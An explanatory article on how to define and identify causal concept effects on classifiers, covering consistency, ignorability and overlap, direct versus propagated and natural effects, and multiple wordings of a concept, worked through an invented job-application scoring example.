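# Identification assumptions for concept effects on classifiers: well-defined interventions, ignorability and overlap

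## What a concept effect is and what must be assumed to measure it

A concept effect is the average change in a classifier's output caused by changing one human-interpretable property of its inputs. A classifier is a program, usually a trained neural network, that takes an input such as a photograph or a letter and returns a score, often the probability of some label. The property, or concept, might be politeness in a complaint or blond hair in a portrait. Auditors want concept effects because a classifier receives only pixels or words, but people ask about broader properties, such as whether a hiring model gives higher scores for experience or only for polished prose.

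The definition comes from *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* by Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), and the literature still uses the abbreviation CaCE. Their opening example is a classifier that recognises bicycles. Cars and bicycles often appear together in its training photographs, but the classifier does not rely on the cars, so editing them out barely changes its output for "bicycle". An explanation method based only on correlations may still identify "car" as a reason for the answer.

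To make the idea exact, write X for the input, f for the classifier and f(X) for its output. C is the concept, equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. Goyal and colleagues place these in a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its causes and from noise:

(C, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(noise₁)

X = g(C, C₁, …, Cₖ, noise₂)

output = f(X)

The function h produces all the concepts together, so they may be correlated. The generative process g turns the concept values into an image or text, and its noise term determines everything the concepts don't specify. The classifier's output depends only on this image or text, so the concepts can affect the output only by changing it.

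The concept is treated as a cause of the image or text. Someone who writes a 7 first intends to write a 7, and that intention leads to the strokes. Likewise, the writer of a polite complaint chose to be polite and then chose the words. This direction looks odd at first because we usually think of detecting a concept in a picture.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same three parts separate and warns that the last, the classifier's prediction, is not the same as the attribute being predicted. A concept effect is an effect on the prediction, so a concept that raises a job applicant's score does not necessarily make the applicant better at the job.

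The concept effect is then

E[f(X) | do(C=1)] − E[f(X) | do(C=0)]

where E stands for an average over inputs. The notation do(C=1), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, marks an intervention: whatever normally determines C gives way to the constant 1, and g produces the input from there. In the equations of Goyal and colleagues the other concepts keep their values. The authors point out that this can be impossible, for instance when two concepts exclude each other.

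The average is defined only for a given population of inputs. Goyal, Shalit and Kim (2019), in the first version of the same paper, allow any distribution of inputs, including one restricted to the examples that the classifier gets wrong. The choice matters whenever a concept's effect varies between inputs. If a concept adds 0.1 to the score of an informal letter and 0.4 to the score of a formal one, its average effect is 0.25 in a population where half the letters are formal and 0.37 in one where 90% are.

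Papers also differ in how they handle a classifier that returns several class probabilities. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, keeps one difference per class. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020), which extended the definition from images to text, adds up the absolute differences. That sum has no sign, and for a two-class model it counts every shift twice, so a change of 0.1 in the probability of "accept" becomes an effect of 0.2. Published CaCE values are therefore not always on the same scale.

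### Setting a concept and observing it

Take an invented classifier that scores job applications:

score = 0.2 + 0.1C + 0.6Z

C is 1 if the application mentions leadership, and Z is 1 if its style is formal. The classifier's only input is the text, and the formula summarises how the score depends on these two properties. Changing C while holding Z fixed changes the score by 0.1, which is the concept effect the analyst wants.

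Suppose the analyst does not know the formula and has 1,000 scored applications. People who mention leadership tend to write formally.

| | Formal | Informal | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions leadership | 400 applications, score 0.9 | 100 applications, score 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Does not mention it | 100 applications, score 0.8 | 400 applications, score 0.2 | 0.32 |

The obvious calculation subtracts the lower average from the upper and gets 0.46, more than four times the effect. The surplus of 0.36 is the work of style: 80 per cent of the first group write formally against 20 per cent of the second, and 0.6 times that gap is 0.36. In symbols, the analyst has computed

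E[f(X) | C=1] − E[f(X) | C=0]

which conditions on the concept and does not set it. Picking out all the photographs that contain a bicycle is, as Goyal and colleagues put it in their first version, conditioning and not intervening. Feder and colleagues describe the same trap in political journalism. A commentator's adjectives depend on which politician the article is about, so comparing articles with and without positive adjectives also compares articles about different people. The two formulas agree only when nothing else that moves the output travels with the concept.

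Goyal and colleagues built a case in which the true effect is known. Each image shows one bar, and the classifier's task is to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the biased version, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars are red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars are green. They recoloured every test image, kept the bar's position and width the same, and compared the classifier's outputs. Colour had zero effect, because the network had learned not to use it. With equal numbers of each orientation and a classifier that makes no mistakes, the average output would still differ by 0.8 between green and red images.

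More elaborate methods can fail here too. TCAV, an explanation method from 2018, looks for a direction inside the network that corresponds to a concept and measures how often a small push along it raises the score for a class. It gave colour 1.0, the highest possible value. The paper reporting this result suggests that the correlation between colour and label probably caused the error, but it did not isolate the cause.

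### Identification comes before estimation

Adding a million more applications of the same kind would make the 0.46 more precise but leave it just as far from 0.1. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identification, which concerns what one could learn from infinitely many samples, from estimation, which concerns how close one can get with n samples. Everything that follows is about identification.

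*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) defines a causal quantity as identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two processes that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same observable data also agree on the quantity. The example fails this test if the analyst records only C and the average scores. A second classifier with the rule 0.32 + 0.46C, which does not depend on style, yields the same averages of 0.78 and 0.32, but its concept effect is 0.46, while the first classifier's is 0.1. To identify the effect, the analyst needs more variables or more assumptions.

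### The three assumptions

Let X(1) be the input that the generative process would have produced if C had been set to 1, and X(0) the input if C had been set to 0. Only one of the two exists for any real application. Let A be the adjustment variables, the properties that the analyst will hold fixed. In the example, A is Z. The standard method of inferring the effect from data, which Hernán and Robins also follow in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), relies on three conditions.

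Consistency ties the imagined inputs to the real ones:

if C = c, then f(X) = f(X(c))

Consistency requires that an application that mentions leadership receive the same score it would have received if someone had intervened to make it mention leadership. Without consistency, the observed scores are not evidence about the intervention. The assumption also presupposes that "set C to 1" specifies one definite change, or at least a definite mixture of changes. If "mentions leadership" covers both leading a chess club and leading a department of 200 people, the intervention may have no single average effect.

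Stith and colleagues also list the requirement that the treatment of one unit must not alter the outcome of another. A fixed classifier that scores each application separately meets this requirement, but a system that ranks applicants against each other does not.

Ignorability concerns what else comes along with the concept:

f(X(c)) is independent of C, given A, for c = 0 and c = 1

Among equally formal applications, those that mention leadership must not differ systematically from the rest in anything else that affects the score. Otherwise, the comparison attributes the effects of those other differences to leadership, as the raw difference of 0.46 did with the effect of style. Bjøru and colleagues make a version of this assumption in their framework, that every unnamed factor in the input, such as the background of a photograph, is independent of the named concepts.

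Medical researchers usually secure ignorability by assigning the treatment at random. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* why this is not enough for text. They study human readers rather than classifiers, and use a language model to produce texts with more or less of some feature. An experimenter can randomise which reader gets which text, but changing the intended feature usually changes other properties of the text too, and randomising who reads it does not separate the feature from those properties.

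Overlap requires both values of the concept to occur at every value of the adjustment variables:

0 < P(C=1 | A=a) < 1 for every a that occurs

If no informal application mentioned leadership, the data would contain no scores for informal applications that do, so we could not learn from the data what score they receive. The probability in the middle is the propensity. In the example, it is 0.8 for formal applications and 0.2 for informal ones, both well within the limits.

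Together the three conditions give a formula that contains only observable quantities:

E[f(X) | do(C=c)] = Σₐ E[f(X) | C=c, A=a] · P(A=a)

The derivation starts with the average of f(X(c)) over all inputs and splits it by the value of A. Within one value a, ignorability makes the inputs with C=c representative of all inputs with that a, so we can use their average for the whole group. Overlap guarantees that such inputs exist. Consistency then lets us replace f(X(c)), which is not recorded for every input, with the recorded f(X). For the applications, the difference is 0.9 − 0.8 among the formal ones and 0.3 − 0.2 among the informal ones. Each group is half the data, so the answer is 0.1. The naive calculation used the same four scores but gave the formal ones a weight of 0.8 in one average and 0.2 in the other.

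Goyal and colleagues gave this formula, known as the backdoor adjustment, in their first version. It requires the analyst to control for every concept that shapes the image and also affects C, and they acknowledged that nothing guarantees a complete list. They believed that partial control is better than none in most cases. This is reasonable, but if two unlabelled properties push the score in opposite directions and cancel, adjusting for only one of them makes the estimate worse. Stith and colleagues note that ignorability is untestable in practice, so the data cannot show whether the analyst has controlled for enough concepts.

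*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) adds a fourth condition. Like Feldman and colleagues, it studies the effect of texts on readers, but it adjusts for a learned numerical summary of the document because nobody has labelled the relevant properties. It therefore requires the summary to keep everything about those properties that bears on the outcome.

### Where the ignorance lies

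When we measure a concept's effect on a classifier, the missing item is an input, whereas in most causal inference it is an outcome. If a patient takes a drug and recovers, we cannot observe what would have happened to that patient without it. But if we had the letter the same applicant would have written without the leadership passage, we could run it through f and read off the answer. Goyal and colleagues show this difference in their causal diagram, using a thick arrow from image to output for a mechanism that can be inspected and thin arrows from concepts to image for one that usually cannot.

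Access to f therefore removes only part of the difficulty. It is easy to change a pixel and score the result, but no pixel is the concept "bicycle". The remaining uncertainty is about the generative process g. The effect depends on g, so Goyal and colleagues' definition includes g as a subscript on the average. For example, pasting a stock picture of a car into a street scene is one generative process, and people parking cars on real streets is another, with different shadows and neighbouring objects. The same classifier can have different concept effects under the two processes.

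Where an experimenter controls g, the effect can be computed directly, without adjusting for anything. The coloured bars are one example. Toker and colleagues built another, a set of personal statements for job applications, which is close to the running example. They wrote the equations for the applicants' attributes and had the language model GPT-4o turn the values into prose, with its random choices switched off so that they could rerun the process with one attribute changed. The resulting effects are exact for that artificial process, but Toker and colleagues do not present its equations as the causal structure of real applications. For natural images, Goyal and colleagues trained a generator to imitate g, so the accuracy of the measured effect depends on how good the imitation is.

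Another approach is to define the concepts inside the network. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains an added module that gives each concept its own vector and lets the input reach the output only through those vectors. Ignorability between concept vectors and output then holds by construction, because the designers know every path. However, this approach answers a narrower question. The paper states that it measures the effects of the model's internal concept representations on its output, not the effects of inputs. An employer who wants to know what happens when an applicant adds a line about leadership is asking about the input, and answering that question still requires assuming, imitating or controlling the step from concept to text.

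## Deciding what stays fixed when the concept changes

"The effect of mentioning leadership" can refer to several quantities. Given an application that does not mention leadership, an analyst could insert one sentence about it and leave every other word alone. The analyst could also imagine the application the same person would have written after deciding to present themselves as a leader, which might be more formal throughout. A third option is to compare the application with those of people who do mention leadership, who may differ in other ways too. All three comparisons change C from 0 to 1, but they can give different estimates.

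To see how far apart the numbers can be, keep the classifier from before, score = 0.2 + 0.1C + 0.6Z, but add some detail about where formal style comes from. Half the applicants have had help from a career adviser. Of those, 80 per cent mention leadership, against 20 per cent of the rest. Advice makes people write more formally, and so does the decision to write about leadership:

chance of formal style = 0.2 + 0.2C + 0.4K

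where K is 1 for applicants who had an adviser. Averaged over everyone, setting C to 1 raises the chance of formal style from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Changing one concept and leaving the rest alone

An atomic intervention, as Goyal and colleagues define it, changes only one concept. It overwrites C after all the concepts have received their values, so it cannot alter Z. An informal letter therefore stays informal, and the effect is 0.1.

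Their exception, for concepts that exclude each other, is easy to run into. If the list contains both "currently employed" and "currently unemployed", setting the second to 1 for an employed applicant while leaving the first at 1 would require a letter that no truthful applicant could write. The classifier then has nothing to score, so the average has no meaning.

Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, trace this kind of difficulty to standard causal models. In their example, total cholesterol equals low-density plus high-density cholesterol by arithmetic, not because one causes another, yet a standard model allows an intervention that sets all three to values that do not add up. They extend the models with explicit constraints and a new intervention that disconnects a variable from its causal equation.

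For concepts that exclude each other there is a simpler repair, which is to merge them into one concept with several values. Goyal and colleagues define the effect for a pair of values a and b:

E[f(X) | do(C=a)] − E[f(X) | do(C=b)]

When a concept has more than two values, as with handwritten digits in 13 colours, the analyst also has to name the two values being compared. For example, the effect of changing an applicant from employed to unemployed is separate from the effect of changing the applicant from employed to student.

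Changing a concept inside the network can also produce impossible combinations. One task that Rountree and colleagues study is a driving game with the concepts Left, Right and Straight, exactly one of which applies at any moment. Their method replaces one concept's vector and keeps the others, so in a right-hand bend it can switch on Left while Right is still on. The network still computes an output, because it can process any combination of vectors. But no view of the track corresponds to this combination, so the output doesn't show how the network would respond to any road.

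### Letting the change spread

A propagated intervention also updates the concepts that C causes. If writing about leadership leads applicants to write more formally, the formality comes along:

average score under do(C=1) = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.66

average score under do(C=0) = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.44

The propagated effect is 0.22: 0.1 from the leadership passage plus 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 from the change in style. The adviser adds nothing, because making an applicant mention leadership does not change whether the applicant had an adviser.

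Statisticians call 0.1 the direct effect, 0.12 the indirect effect and 0.22 the total effect. Style is the mediator, the variable through which the indirect effect occurs. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) describes how to obtain each effect for generated images. The direct effect comes from changing the attribute while keeping the mediators at their observed values. The indirect effect comes from keeping the attribute fixed and giving the mediators the values they would have taken after the change. The total effect comes from changing both.

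The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here only because the score is a plain sum. If the classifier gave an extra 0.1 to letters that are both formal and about leadership, the total effect would rise to 0.28. The direct effect, with style as it would be without the leadership passage, would be 0.14, and the indirect effect, with no leadership passage in the letter, would still be 0.12. The remaining 0.02 is the bonus of 0.1 times the 0.2 shift in style, and it belongs to neither effect. Rountree and colleagues include a separate interaction term in their decomposition for such remainders.

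Papers use the terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" differently, which can mislead readers who compare them. In the framework of Bjøru and colleagues, changing one concept while the others stay fixed gives a direct effect. Rountree and colleagues call the effect of the corresponding operation indirect, because they treat the concept vectors as mediators between the network's input and output.

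Bjøru and colleagues computed both kinds of change for classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing glasses". They report the probability that a change flips the classifier's decision, not the average change in its score. For one example, they took young women without makeup whom an attractiveness classifier had rated unattractive. Adding makeup flipped the decision with probability 0.353 when the other concepts stayed fixed, and 0.410 when the change could also affect the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows.

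In one example, the classifier judges whether the person in a photograph is young, and the intervention makes a young woman old. With all other concepts fixed, the probability of a flip is 0, because the classifier still judges her young when the generated picture shows her older but without grey hair or glasses. Adding either one makes the classifier call her old, so the propagated probability, 0.121, is the chance that ageing would have given her at least one of them. Over all the photographs of young people that the classifier had judged young, the two probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.972 and 0.966, because ageing the face is usually enough to flip the classification.

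These propagated figures depend on a causal graph among the concepts. Bjøru and colleagues obtained their graph partly from the data and partly by having a language model choose the direction of the arrows. For makeup, they calculated that the figure could range from 0.401 to 0.442 across all models with the same graph and data. The fixed-concept figure lies outside this range, so the gap between the two figures does not come from their choice of equations, though it could still come from a wrong arrow in the graph. Toker and colleagues avoid this uncertainty because they propagate each change through causal equations they defined themselves.

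### The list of concepts and the generative process

The instruction to hold the other concepts fixed is incomplete until someone lists them. Bjøru and colleagues show this with age. If "young" is the only concept on the list, there is nothing to hold fixed, and its whole influence on the classifier counts as direct. If grey hair and glasses are added, some of that influence counts as indirect. If the list covers every visible feature of a face, age cannot change the picture while they are all held fixed, so its direct effect is 0. The total effect is the same in all three cases.

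The job classifier behaves the same way. With only leadership on the list, the effect is 0.22. Adding style reduces it to 0.1. If the list also contains the job titles, verbs and team sizes that convey leadership in a letter, and the analyst holds them all fixed, the effect is zero.

Bjøru and colleagues conclude that the total effect is the more consistent measure. Their argument is a good reason always to list the concepts held fixed when reporting a direct effect, but a weaker reason to prefer total effects in general. An employer who suspects that the classifier rewards polish rather than experience needs to separate their effects, which the total effect combines. Estimating the total effect also requires the correct causal arrows between concepts, while the direct effect requires only a way to hold the listed concepts fixed.

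The generative process, the g in the subscript of Goyal and colleagues' definition, determines what happens to properties that are not on the list. If style is missing from the list, the effect can differ between two processes even when the classifier, the concept and the list are the same. If g is an applicant writing a letter, an atomic change to leadership also shifts the style in the usual way, and the effect is 0.22. If g is an editor who inserts one sentence, the style stays as it was and the effect is 0.1.

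In one experiment with a g as simple as the editor's, Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. When 99 per cent of the training bathrooms and 1 per cent of the showers contained the object, its effect on the classifier's output for "bathroom" was 0.694. This figure is exact for the cut-out in that position, but not for real objects in real rooms.

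### Isolated and natural effects

For text, the analyst can avoid listing concepts by treating everything except the concept as a single remainder. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, split a text into the attribute of interest and all the rest of its language. Write R for the rest, and f(c, R) for the score of a text with concept value c and remainder R. The isolated effect is

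E[f(1, R) − f(0, R)], with R drawn from P*

The distribution P* is the analyst's choice, and the same P* applies whether the concept is present or absent. Lin and colleagues study human readers, so their definition also averages over people, but a fixed classifier gives every text one score and that average drops out. They single out two choices of P*:

all inputs: P*(R) = P(R)

inputs that have the concept: P*(R) = P(R | C=1)

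In the example, the isolated effect is 0.1 under both, the same as the atomic effect with style on the list. The isolated effect requires no causal graph, because it holds style fixed whether style causes leadership talk, results from it or accompanies it. But R has to represent all the other language in the text, which an analyst can only approximate in practice.

Two years before, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, had defined a natural effect, in which the rest of the text follows its usual distribution for each value of the concept:

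E[f(1, R) | C=1] − E[f(0, R) | C=0]

The natural effect includes differences in correlated language whatever their cause, including a shared cause such as the adviser. Of the applicants who mention leadership, 80 per cent had an adviser, so 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of them write formally. Among those who don't mention it, the share is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 28 per cent. The difference is 0.44, so the natural effect is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.44 = 0.364.

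For a classifier, the natural effect is the raw difference between inputs with and without the concept. Goyal and colleagues compute the same difference in their experiments and label it a non-causal baseline. Both descriptions are defensible. Replacing a pile of letters without leadership by a pile with it really would raise the average score by 0.364, but most of the rise would come from other features of the letters. A little algebra separates the two contributions. The natural effect equals the isolated effect among inputs that have the concept, plus

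E[f(0, R) | C=1] − E[f(0, R) | C=0]

which is the gap that would remain between the two groups if nobody mentioned leadership. Here it is 0.264.

In 2023 Lin and colleagues preferred the natural effect because optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion in people's writing, so it is hard to say what optimism without positive emotion would be. Their 2025 paper gives a case for isolation. If machine-written texts with factual errors also tend to be inflammatory, we cannot tell from the combined effect whether to correct the errors, tone down the language or do both.

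| Quantity | What happens to style | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic effect (style on the list) or isolated effect | Stays the same | 0.1 | Does the classifier itself reward the mention of leadership? |
| Propagated effect | Changes as far as leadership causes it to | 0.22 | How much would applicants gain on average by deciding to write about leadership? |
| Natural effect | Differs as it does between existing letters | 0.364 | How much higher do letters that mention leadership score? |

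Someone auditing the classifier needs the first row. An adviser who wants to predict what a client will gain should use the second row, because the client will write the whole letter. The third row is enough for a recruiter who wants to know which letters will reach the shortlist and doesn't plan to change them.

Whether a concept has any effect can depend on which other concepts are held fixed. In the CV-screening data that Toker and colleagues constructed, gender influences the hiring label only through concepts such as education and work experience. Changing gender therefore affects the label when those concepts change in response, but not when they are held fixed.

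### Over which inputs to average

The isolated effect was 0.1 for every choice of P* because leadership added the same amount to every letter. If we restore the bonus of 0.1 for letters that are both formal and about leadership, the effect depends on P*. Half of all letters are formal, so the isolated effect over all inputs is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15. Among letters that already mention leadership, 72 per cent are formal and the effect is 0.172. Among those that don't, it is 0.128.

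These averages suit different decisions. An employer deciding whether to delete leadership passages before scoring needs 0.172, since deletion affects only the letters that have such passages. An adviser who would urge the remaining applicants to add one sentence and change nothing else needs 0.128. The average over letters with the concept also requires only that each letter with leadership have a comparable letter without it, not the reverse.

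The target population can also be a different corpus. In *Text-Transport*, Lin and colleagues estimated how five categories of words affect whether readers judge a comment to be hate speech, on Reddit and on Gab, a site users sometimes move to after other platforms block them. Internet slang, words of insight and references to family made Gab comments seem less hateful but had no significant effect on Reddit. These are natural effects on human readers, so part of the difference may come from the language that surrounds such words on each site. Similarly, an effect on a classifier measured with Reddit comments need not hold for Gab comments.

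Profanity also had a larger estimated effect on Gab, although the difference was not statistically significant. Lin and colleagues suggest that the profanity there is harsher. Giving both sites the same surrounding language would not remove that difference, because "contains profanity" would still refer to harsher words on Gab than on the other site.

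## Specifying the change when a concept has many wordings or appearances

A mild oath and a slur both count as profanity, so the instruction "add profanity to this comment" does not specify what to add. Most concepts are similarly loose. Someone who wears glasses may wear thin reading glasses or mirrored sunglasses, and an application can mention leadership in a stock phrase or in a job title. Each wording or appearance is a realization of the concept. If a classifier scores the realizations differently, "set C to 1" does not yet determine a single average output.

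Statisticians call this the problem of multiple versions of treatment. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use surgery as their example. Survival may depend on which surgeon operates, so a patient has no single outcome "under surgery". Their solution is to write the treatment and its version separately. For a classifier, let V be the realization and X(1, v) the input that would exist if the concept were present through realization v. The consistency assumption then splits into two parts:

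if C = 1 and V = v, then f(X) = f(X(1, v))

f(X(1, v)) = f(X(1, v′)) for any two realizations v and v′

The first line assumes very little. An application that contains the title "head of department" gets the score it would have got if someone had inserted that title. The second line, known as treatment variation irrelevance, is a much stronger assumption, because it requires every way of mentioning leadership to get the same score. The simple form of consistency, f(X) = f(X(c)), needs both. Stith and colleagues include the second requirement, that a treatment has no hidden versions with different effects, among their assumptions about how the data are generated.

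### The effect as a weighted average

Suppose the job classifier responds to three ways of mentioning leadership as follows, with style held fixed.

| Realization | Change in score | Share among all applicants | Share among applicants for senior posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase ("strong leadership skills") | +0.02 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Management job title ("head of department") | +0.30 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
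| Office in a club ("captain of the chess club") | −0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

To get one number from the three, write w(v) for the share of interventions that use realization v, and suppose that the choice of wording does not depend on the rest of the letter. The average output under the intervention is then

E[f(X) | do(C=1)] = Σᵥ w(v) · E[f(X(1, v))]

The weights add up to 1, so we can subtract the average score without the concept inside the sum:

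concept effect = Σᵥ w(v) · δ(v), where δ(v) = E[f(X(1, v)) − f(X(0))]

With the weights of all applicants, this gives 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.100, so the 0.1 in the original scoring formula can be an average of this kind. With the weights of senior applicants, the same classifier gives 0.184.

If all the δ(v) were equal, the weights would not matter. Otherwise, the effect is defined only once the analyst states the weights. Different weights can give any value from −0.02 to 0.30, so the choice can change the sign of the effect.

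In the structural model of Goyal and colleagues, the noise term of the generative process g determines the wording, so g implicitly sets the weights on the wordings, and do(C=1) has one value for a given g. But for real letters, g is unknown and can change over time. If applicants learn that job titles help and use them more often, the effect of mentioning leadership can rise from 0.100 to 0.184 without any change to the classifier.

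The absence of a concept can also have several realizations. An editor might delete the leadership sentence or replace it with one about teamwork. If the classifier adds 0.05 for teamwork, replacing the sentence reduces the effect from 0.10 to 0.05. The formula then needs a second set of weights, for C = 0.

A positive average effect is also little evidence about the effect of any one realization. VanderWeele and Hernán caution that "treatment is better than control" always refers to the current way of assigning versions. Here, leadership raises the classifier's output on average, but the chess captain version lowers it by 0.02.

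### When the wording depends on the writer

The weights can differ between kinds of letter. Suppose that formal letters use the three wordings in proportions 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and informal letters use them in proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The effect is then 0.128 among formal letters and 0.072 among informal ones. Half of all letters are formal, so the average is still 0.100. The classifier adds the same amount for a given wording in both styles, but an analyst who sees only the label "mentions leadership" could easily conclude that it gives formal writers a larger bonus for mentioning leadership.

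VanderWeele and Hernán treat the version as coming first and the label second. This order suits text, because the applicant writes particular words and the analyst then decides that they amount to leadership. Under this ordering, VanderWeele and Hernán prove that the usual adjustment formula compares two arms of an imaginary trial. Within each level of the adjustment variables, one arm gets a version drawn at random from those that occur with C = 1 at that level, and the other gets one drawn at random from those that occur with C = 0. This result requires ignorability for the wordings themselves. For example, among equally formal letters, those with a job title must not differ from those with a stock phrase in anything else that affects the score.

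A career adviser has a different intervention in mind, which is to tell everyone to mention leadership and let them find their own words. Suppose half the applicants have managed staff. Of these, 80 per cent mention leadership, always through a job title. Only 20 per cent of the others mention it, always with the stock phrase. Experience affects the score in no other way. Among the letters that mention leadership, the average gain is

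0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.244

But if everyone followed the advice, half would write a job title and half a stock phrase, for an average gain of 0.16.

The difference arises because experience influences whether and how people mention leadership. VanderWeele and Hernán show that estimating the effect of the general advice requires adjusting for every such common cause, even one that affects the outcome only through the treatment and its version. Their medical example is a health plan that affects who has surgery and which surgeon they get. Calculating the figure of 0.244 requires no data on experience, provided that absence has only one version. That figure is the effect among people who already mention leadership, and it would mislead the adviser.

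### Totals, counts and other aggregates

The same ambiguity affects quantities that add up several components. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use the example of total cholesterol. Its low-density part (LDL) promotes heart disease, and its high-density part (HDL) protects against it. In their invented numbers, the probability of heart disease at a medium total is 0.8 with high LDL and low HDL, but 0.1 with low LDL and high HDL. A doctor who sets total cholesterol to medium could produce either combination.

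Among people who happen to have a medium total, their frequencies imply an average probability of about 0.61, which neither manipulation would produce. A randomized trial would not solve the problem, because it would measure only the effect of the drug the researchers used. The data would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total could have given a very different result. Generated counterfactuals carry the same risk. If a rewriting program always adds leadership through the stock phrase, a thousand rewritten letters will give a precise estimate of 0.02 that applies only to that phrase.

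Spirtes and Scheines also give a version in which only total cholesterol matters for heart disease, so both ways of reaching a medium level give a probability of 0.3. Setting the total then has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on another disease that depends only on HDL is still ambiguous. An intervention is therefore well-defined relative to an outcome, and *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* states the requirement this way. For example, "mentions leadership" may be precise enough for a classifier that scores all three wordings equally but too vague for one that scores them differently.

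Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, define an intervention on an aggregate to include a probability distribution over the detailed states that produce it. They imagine two shops with identical sales records for two products, whose sales vary independently. Suppose the products are priced at 1 and 3 and their sales are equally variable. One owner sets total sales while letting the mix of products follow past records, and finds that an extra sale brings in 2 on average. The other reaches the target by advertising only the more expensive product, and finds that an extra sale brings in 3. A regression of revenue on total sales gives 2 in both shops. This matches the first owner's experiment, but to the second owner the relationship looks confounded, although nothing confounds the sales of the individual products.

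Zhu and colleagues propose a default, the natural micro-realization, which uses the mix found in the data at the chosen value of the aggregate. For leadership, this means weighting each wording by its frequency in the corpus. This is sensible because it describes letters that people really write, but it ties the result to that corpus. Both 0.100 and 0.184 are natural in this sense, for different applicants.

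*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that an intervention that copies the observed distribution at a given total also copies any confounding, so components with no effect can appear to have one. The analyst should therefore draw only the leadership wording from the corpus and leave the rest of each letter unchanged. Drawing whole letters would also change the style, so the result would be the natural effect described in the previous section instead of the isolated effect.

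Counts need special care because they can combine mentions that have different effects. Suppose an analyst replaces "mentions leadership" with the number of mentions, and that most letters with one mention contain a job title while most with two contain two stock phrases. If the gains are additive, a job title adds 0.30 and two stock phrases add 0.04, so moving from one mention to two seems to lower the score by 0.26, even though adding a stock phrase to any letter raises its score. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) calls such comparisons incongruent and shows that they can make the effect of an aggregate hard to interpret even without any selection into treatment.

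In *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), even the direction of causation between two averages depends on which actions are available. The direction between a concept and a fixed classifier's score cannot depend on the available actions, because the classifier computes the score from the finished input.

### The dispute over well-defined interventions

Epidemiologists disagree about whether a cause has an effect at all before anyone specifies how to change it. Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman concluded that studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency because they do not specify the interventions they compare. Two ways of changing a person's body mass index, such as diet and exercise, can lead to different mortality even if the person ends up at the same index. Hernán later used the example of whether drinking water kills, which has no clear answer until we know, say, that the water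 comes from a contaminated pump. He advises adding detail until no meaningful vagueness remains.

This view has a strong practical case. People act through particular interventions, and they cannot predict the effect of their own from an average over unspecified ones. For example, an applicant who reads that leadership adds 0.1 to the classifier's output and then mentions the chess club will gain less than expected.

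Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that Hernán and Taubman confuse a state with the means of bringing it about. In Pearl's framework, do(obesity = x) refers to a minimal, hypothetical change that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact except what responds to obesity. The side effects of diet and exercise are therefore not effects of obesity. Pearl compares obesity to tyre pressure, which nobody can change without altering the temperature, the volume or the amount of gas, though we can still speak sensibly of its effect on how bumpy a ride is. Pearl adds that, by the strict criterion, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ.

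Knowledge of this kind can also be used to judge many different policies. The effect of smoking on cancer is a fairly stable biological fact, whereas the effect of cigarette advertising depends on how people in a given society respond to advertisements. Pearl also argues that consistency is a theorem in a structural causal model, since each counterfactual follows from the equations, and not an assumption that can fail.

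Pearl's reply is enough for some concepts. The effect of making a bar red, with its shape and position unchanged, is the same whether an analyst recolours the old image or draws a new one. "Mentions leadership" is more like a list of alternatives joined by "or". Pearl discusses such cases too, using the instruction to paint a wall red or blue, and says that they yield a range of values unless one adds assumptions. For the job classifier, the range is −0.02 to 0.30. The two camps give the analyst much the same advice about a concept like this, because the weights are the kind of assumption that Pearl's account requires.

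Researchers must still decide which concrete edits count as changing the concept. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. Sofia predicts what will happen if Omar intervenes on a variable B. Omar's first action does not set B to the proposed value. His second does, but the outcome contradicts the prediction, and Sofia objects that he also changed another variable, A. The outcome of his third action matches the prediction, and Sofia declares it confirmed. If an action counts as the intended intervention only when its result agrees with the model, no experiment can refute the model. The paper proves that four requirements, each reasonable by itself, together imply this circularity.

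The same exchange could occur in an audit. A vendor claims that leadership adds 0.1 to the score, but the auditor inserts a job title and measures 0.30. The vendor replies that a title also conveys seniority, so the auditor changed more than leadership. The objection may be correct, but if the vendor can raise it after every unwelcome result, no test can contradict the claim. The two sides therefore need to agree on which edits are admissible before they score anything.

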